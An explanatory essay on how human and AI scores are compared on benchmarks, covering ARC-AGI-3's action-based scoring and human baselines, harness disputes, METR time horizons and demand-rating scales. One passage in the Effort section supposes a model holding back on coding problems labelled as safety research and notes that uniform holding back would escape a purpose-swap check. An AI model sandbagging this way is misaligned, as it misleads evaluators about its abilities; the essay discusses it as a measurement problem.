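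Models also differ from one another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as if they were particular people, whose demographic details they were given. For each pair of models, between 16 and 22 items differed significantly in how strongly the answer depended on the trait being measured. A test that works the same way for people and one model might therefore not work the same way for another model.

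These studies concern personality, which has no right answers, so the same failures need not occur on logic puzzles. But some results on reasoning also suggest that invariance fails. On ConceptARC, o3 did better than people on counting tasks but much worse on tasks about removing stray cells. If each task were equally difficult for people and o3, whichever was more able would usually do better on both types. Because people saw images and o3 read text, we can't tell how much of the reversal came from the format.

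*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses item difficulties estimated from people to assess answers written by models. It uses the Rasch model, a simpler version of the formula above in which every item has the same discrimination. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't established invariance between human and model answers. Without invariance, a model's place on the human scale shows how its answers compare with people's, but not that it has the same ability as a person at that point.

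### Effort

A low score may also mean that the subject didn't try hard. Suppose 90% of participants in an online study get 80% of four-option questions right, and the other 10% click at random. The average score will be 74.5%. Researchers often exclude people who fail simple attention checks, which is reasonable, but excluding people because they did badly on the test itself would inflate the human score.

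Paying people doesn't always help. The bonus for solving Wason's card problem made no clear difference, perhaps because it was too small or because the problem was too hard for extra effort to help much. People also get tired. As Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) note in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, researchers can run a program many times without worrying about fatigue. This is true of a language model if each task starts a new session, but some models do worse after many unrelated problems in one session.

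A model's effort is partly the amount of text it writes before answering. On the 108 *A2RBench* tasks, GPT-5 scored 38.0% and used about 3,200 tokens per task, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 23.1% and used about 990. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of reasoning and the choice of strategy rather than to ability alone. GPT-5.2 used about as many tokens as GPT-5.4 but scored only 17.6%, so token use doesn't fully explain the scores. People had unlimited time on these tasks, so a fair comparison would at least test each model at its highest reasoning effort.

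A model's effort could also depend on what a task appears to be for. Suppose a model solved fewer coding problems when testers described them as safety research than when testers described the same problems as routine product work. The problems would require the same skill, so the lower score would reflect how the model approached the work.

Testers can check whether a model is holding back by giving it the same problem with different stated purposes and comparing the results. This check would miss a model that held back equally under every purpose, and the model would look less able than it is.

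## Scales that rank humans and models together

How people and models rank on the same test can depend on what the testers count, even under fair conditions. The percentage of correct answers is enough when everyone answers the same questions once, but it is less useful when one player wins a game in 20 moves and another in 200, or when some tasks take a person two minutes and others a week. Researchers have therefore built scales that compare a model's actions with people's, measure tasks by how long a human expert needs, or rate what each task demands.

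### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation counts players' actions in ARC-AGI-3, the successor to its grid puzzles. The test has 135 small games, 25 of them public. Each shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells them what the controls do or how to win.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the public game LS20, in which the player carries a symbol to a goal and has to make it match a target on the way. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. Energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. The player has to discover all of this by trial and error.

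The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, while later levels combine several rules. To make sure players couldn't pass the later levels by luck, the foundation had a program make a million random moves. Only inputs that affect the game count as actions, so a model can think or run code for any length of time without lowering its score.

### From actions to a score

For each level a model completes, the basic score is

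level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, explains that squaring the ratio keeps inefficient play from earning much credit. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. The real games have at least six levels, but the calculation is easier to follow with five, whose weights add up to 15:

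| Result | Calculation | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| All five levels at twice the human actions | Each level scores 0.25 | 25% |
| Levels 1 to 4 at the human pace, level 5 unfinished | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 | 66.7% |
| Levels 1 to 4 at the human pace, level 5 at twice the human actions | (10 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 | 75% |

A system that finished every game with three times the human actions would score 11%, so a player who never solves the hardest level can score far higher than one who solves everything slowly. The forum user momom2 criticizes the squaring for this reason, arguing that the score is informative mainly for systems already close to human pace.

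The rules also limit the reward for beating the human pace. In ARC Prize's current documentation, a level can earn at most 1.15, but the formula in the technical report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32. A player who uses 20% fewer actions than the baseline on each of the first four levels could use almost 20% more than the baseline on level 5 and still score 100% under the documentation's limit, or about 68% more under the formula. A player can therefore get a perfect score under either version without matching the human pace on every level. Under both versions, a game score cannot exceed 100% or the weighted share of levels completed.

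Testers also stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The foundation considers the effect negligible, since a level finished at that point would score only 4%. But a stopped model also can't reach the later levels, which count for more.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation tested each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco who had never seen it. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people finished every level. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, some of which may have been earlier versions of others.

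When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game passed this test. As with ARC-AGI-2, that doesn't mean a typical person can finish a typical game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another, BP35. The public games are also meant to be easier than the private ones.

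Requiring at least two of ten people to finish a game is a lenient filter. If only one person in five could finish a certain game, the chance that at least two of ten would do so is 62%. The filter is reasonable for showing that people can finish a game without special training, which is what the foundation wanted to know.

The baseline for each level is even more selective, because it uses only the people who completed that level. The foundation ranks them by number of actions and takes the middle person, or whichever of the middle two took more actions if the number of people is even. Only two people completed the last level of BP35, so its baseline would come from the one who took more actions, although 12 others tried the game and never finished it.

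Suppose four of ten people complete a level, in 40, 50, 60 and 90 actions. The baseline is 60. With the documentation's limit, those four would score 115%, 115%, 100% and 44%, while the other six would score zero. The average for all ten would be 37%, although the "human" score on this scale is 100%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but this one falls within momom2's rough estimate of 40% to 80%. The human results are higher because the foundation excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort and didn't count attempts of 30 actions or fewer.

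The foundation originally used the second-best person on each level as the baseline. In 2026 it switched to the middle finisher because one lucky choice could determine the result on some levels. This change and a higher limit on level scores together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The baseline now represents a fairly typical successful player, who still performs better than a typical player overall.

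### From under 1% to 100% in 2026

The best models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The table shows selected official results since then. The standard harness lets a model carry notes from one move to the next. A provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

| Results | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
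|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from the foundation's annual results, as Faisal reported them. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest with the standard harness. The best entry in the foundation's own competition, which had separate rules, scored 72.56%.

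The dispute over harnesses began in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest moves.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaced a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The higher score was still below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

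### Which harness matches a person who remembers

The case for the adapter is that people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A tester in San Francisco who suspected that a blue marker rotated the symbol could test the idea on the next move without working it out again. Someone who forgot their thoughts after every move and had to rely on notes would probably play badly too, and few people would blame their reasoning. OpenAI also points out that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The two settings contain no information about the games.

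The foundation argues for a minimal harness because people can build their own knowledge of a task into the software. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built using a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation wants to measure how well a system handles games nobody prepared it for, as human testers also have to. A shared harness also makes models from different companies easier to compare.

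These arguments support different uses of the test. The Duke result is a good reason to distrust software built around particular games, but it doesn't give the same reason to distrust a general-purpose memory. The adapter allows a closer comparison between a model and a person who remembers, but it preserves reasoning that outsiders can't read, so they can't check exactly what the model carries from one move to the next. The standard harness is more useful for measuring how well a model manages when it has to decide what to write down.

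GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol under both test conditions. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. With reasoning retained and long histories summarized, Astra scored 99.9% on private games, whereas Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public ones. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) rightly objects that people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. However, the headline goes too far in denying that the model contributed to the higher score.

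It is less clear which part of the adapter helped Astra. Constantin notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none". There should be little private reasoning to retain at that setting, so a better record of the game may have mattered more.

Other harnesses add tools as well as memory. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Schema, the harness built by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write a program that predicts what each action will do. Schema checks the program against every past move, uses it to search for a plan, and carries out the plan until a prediction fails. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its ordinary coding harness and 99.2% in Schema, where it used 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

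The researchers also tested Schema with parts removed. On the ten hardest public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full system, 58.8% when it had to describe the rules in prose instead of a program, and 52.4% when the software no longer stopped a plan after a failed prediction. Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments if they have the right harness.

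This is good evidence of what a model and its software can do together, but it is a less fair comparison with people. Schema can try thousands of moves in its own simulation without any of them counting as actions, while the human testers had to imagine their moves. A fairer comparison would give people a similar simulator or remove the model's.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Most work doesn't consist of countable moves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers estimate the human time for each task and then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

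P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × log₂(H / t)))

Here *t* is the human time, *H* is the model's time horizon, and *s* is how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. The formula is a version of the item response model that uses human time instead of an estimated difficulty.

If *s* is 1 and the horizon is four hours, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, and the model succeeds 88% of the time. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and success falls to 12%. The model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half, and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. These shorter lengths therefore matter more than the four-hour horizon to an employer who needs reliable work.

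A model with a four-hour horizon is estimated to succeed at half of the tasks that take an expert four hours. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the test, which have mostly involved software. The four hours refer to the expert's time, and the model may finish in minutes or fail after much longer.

### Where the human times come from

METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and measures each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one programmer finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. A third who gives up doesn't affect the figure, so the scale has the same bias towards successful people as ARC-AGI-3. In METR's 2025 study, experts failed about half of their attempts at a set of mostly longer tasks, so people would also have a limited time horizon if researchers scored them the same way as models.

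Long tasks are expensive to test on people. METR (2026) said in a January update that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. An estimate can be badly wrong, particularly when the person making it has never done the task. If METR listed every long task at twice its true length, the time horizons of the strongest models would be too high, even if it recorded every success and failure correctly.

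The uncertainty was already large in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test contained few tasks long enough for that model to fail.

### The latest figures

In METR's original data, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a little more than a threefold increase per year. METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year.

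Progress was faster than some specialists had expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the result is close to the upper end of that forecast. Uncertainty about long tasks makes the exact figure doubtful, but it is much less plausible that measurement error explains the whole increase since 2025.

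METR added longer tasks and tasks that require judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

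These failures limit what an employer can learn from the horizon. Making a program pass a set of tests and choosing a promising research question might each take an expert a week. A model can check its progress on the first task and correct its mistakes, but it may get no clear sign of failure on the second. Developers also find it easier to train models on work that a program can check, so two tasks may have the same length on the scale even though models have had far more practice on one kind.

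### An uneven ruler

Human time is a useful measure of difficulty only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Under METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data.

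Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose with the logarithm of human time, roughly as METR assumed. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady pace would appear to improve faster while its horizon was between two and 30 minutes.

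This shows that equal steps on the scale don't always represent equal gains in ability. It doesn't undermine the claim that newer models can complete longer tasks, and current horizons are far above 30 minutes. Fithian recommends publishing the horizons with plots of how task difficulty varies with the time humans take, especially as researchers add longer tasks.

The time a task takes a person can also reflect several sources of difficulty. Copying 500 addresses by hand takes hours but requires almost no reasoning, while finding the flaw in a short proof may take just as long because the reasoning is hard. If a model does well on the first task and badly on the second, tasks of that length are not equally difficult for it, and its time horizon depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains.

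### Rating what each task demands

In 2025 Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced general scales that keep such demands separate. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand, from 0 to 5 or higher. The demands include attention, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of particular fields. They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to about 16,000 items from 20 existing benchmarks, so each item has 18 ratings instead of a single difficulty rating.

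The pencil problem, for example, would rate low on quantitative reasoning and near zero on specialist knowledge. The Palmyrene inscription from Humanity's Last Exam would rate high on knowledge. Using such profiles, Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam intended to test logical reasoning also required specialist knowledge.

The researchers then tested 15 language models on the items. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This resembles METR's horizon, but each model gets a profile of abilities instead of a single length of time.

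Suppose a model reaches level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in knowledge. One new question requires level 4 reasoning and level 1 knowledge, while another requires level 1 reasoning and level 4 knowledge. Both questions have the same average demand, but the model's profile predicts that it is much more likely to get the first one right. The profile may also help explain a failure on the second.

Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer an item correctly. It was right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is hard to judge alone, because if a model answers 80% of items correctly, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time. The better evidence is that the program outperformed predictors that used the text of the items directly, especially on tasks and benchmarks that the researchers had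 left out of its training.

Predicting success on new kinds of items is a harder test than showing that scores correlate on old benchmarks. But good predictions don't prove that each rubric measures a separate ability. A rating for reasoning could predict failure partly because questions that demand more reasoning also tend to be longer.

Using a language model as the rater makes it practical to label thousands of items, but it creates a risk of shared errors. If GPT-4o rates a misleading question as easy, other models may fail it for the same reason. The rubrics can also miss difficulties that models have and people don't. Counting the letters in "strawberry" would get a low difficulty rating on almost any scale written by people, although language models were known for getting it wrong.

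To place people on these scales, researchers would have to give them the same items as the models and estimate their abilities in the same way. The ratings alone aren't enough, because a level 3 question might be easy for an adult and hard for a model, or the reverse.

### When the order changes

Each scale keeps something constant and ignores other differences:

| Scale | What it holds fixed | What it leaves out |
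|---|---|---|
| Actions (ARC-AGI-3) | The games, and the number of actions successful people needed | Thinking time, money, computation and earlier practice |
| Human time (METR) | The time successful experts needed | The model's own time and costs |
| Rated demands (Zhou and colleagues) | The rubrics for rating tasks | Resources used, and difficulties missing from the rubrics |

Choosing whether to score actions or time can reverse a ranking, even between two people. Suppose Ana finishes a game in 40 actions and 20 minutes, and Ben finishes it in 80 actions and five minutes. If Ana's result is the baseline, Ben scores 25% on actions but is four times as fast. Neither actions nor time is the true measure of how well they reason. Actions matter more if each one is dangerous or expensive, such as a laboratory experiment, and time matters more in an emergency.

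GPT-6 Astra outranks the typical successful person on ARC-AGI-3 when the measure is the number of actions used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% result cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

People were cheaper, so the ranking by money was the opposite of the ranking by actions. The testers averaged about six attempts each, so with a typical fee of $130 and the bonuses, an attempt cost about $24. At the 42% success rate of the public games, each finished game cost less than $60. The private games are harder, but even at a 20% success rate, the cost would be about $115. These figures leave out recruitment and the testing centre, and they use study fees rather than ordinary wages.

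Thinking longer about each move can cost less overall. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at the highest effort. It finished games in fewer actions at the highest effort, so the testers called the model fewer times.

Successful human attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, but the foundation's scores don't include how long models took. Constantin reports that Astra was about 3.66 times as fast with the adapter as with the standard harness, on runs that both completed. A company can also run 55 copies of a model at once, so the whole set may take little longer than the slowest game. Hiring 55 human testers would also shorten the wait, but not the total hours worked.

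Whether a model is cheaper than a human expert can depend on the cost of checking the model's work, which METR's time horizon doesn't include. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and always finishes a certain four-hour task, for $400. A model's attempt costs $30 and succeeds half the time, so a success takes two attempts on average. If a program can check each attempt instantly, a success costs $60. If the expert needs an hour to check each attempt, a success costs $260. If checking takes two hours, a success costs $460, more than the expert charges to do the task.

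Limiting computation can change a model's position on the scale even more. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model can probably handle tasks of 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without written reasoning, compared with about a working week under METR's usual conditions. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so their ratio isn't a precise measure of what written reasoning adds. But giving the model one position on the scale without stating how much it could write would be misleading.

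Computation is also the hardest of these quantities to compare between people and models. Testers can count a model's tokens, but people don't think in tokens. Energy would apply to both, but researchers would still have to decide whether to include training. A developer can spread the energy used to train a model over billions of uses, while each person tested had to grow up separately. Counting only the test leaves out most of the learning that people and models bring to it. Counting everything beforehand means comparing a large share of the world's text with an adult's years of seeing, moving and talking, and no established unit covers both.
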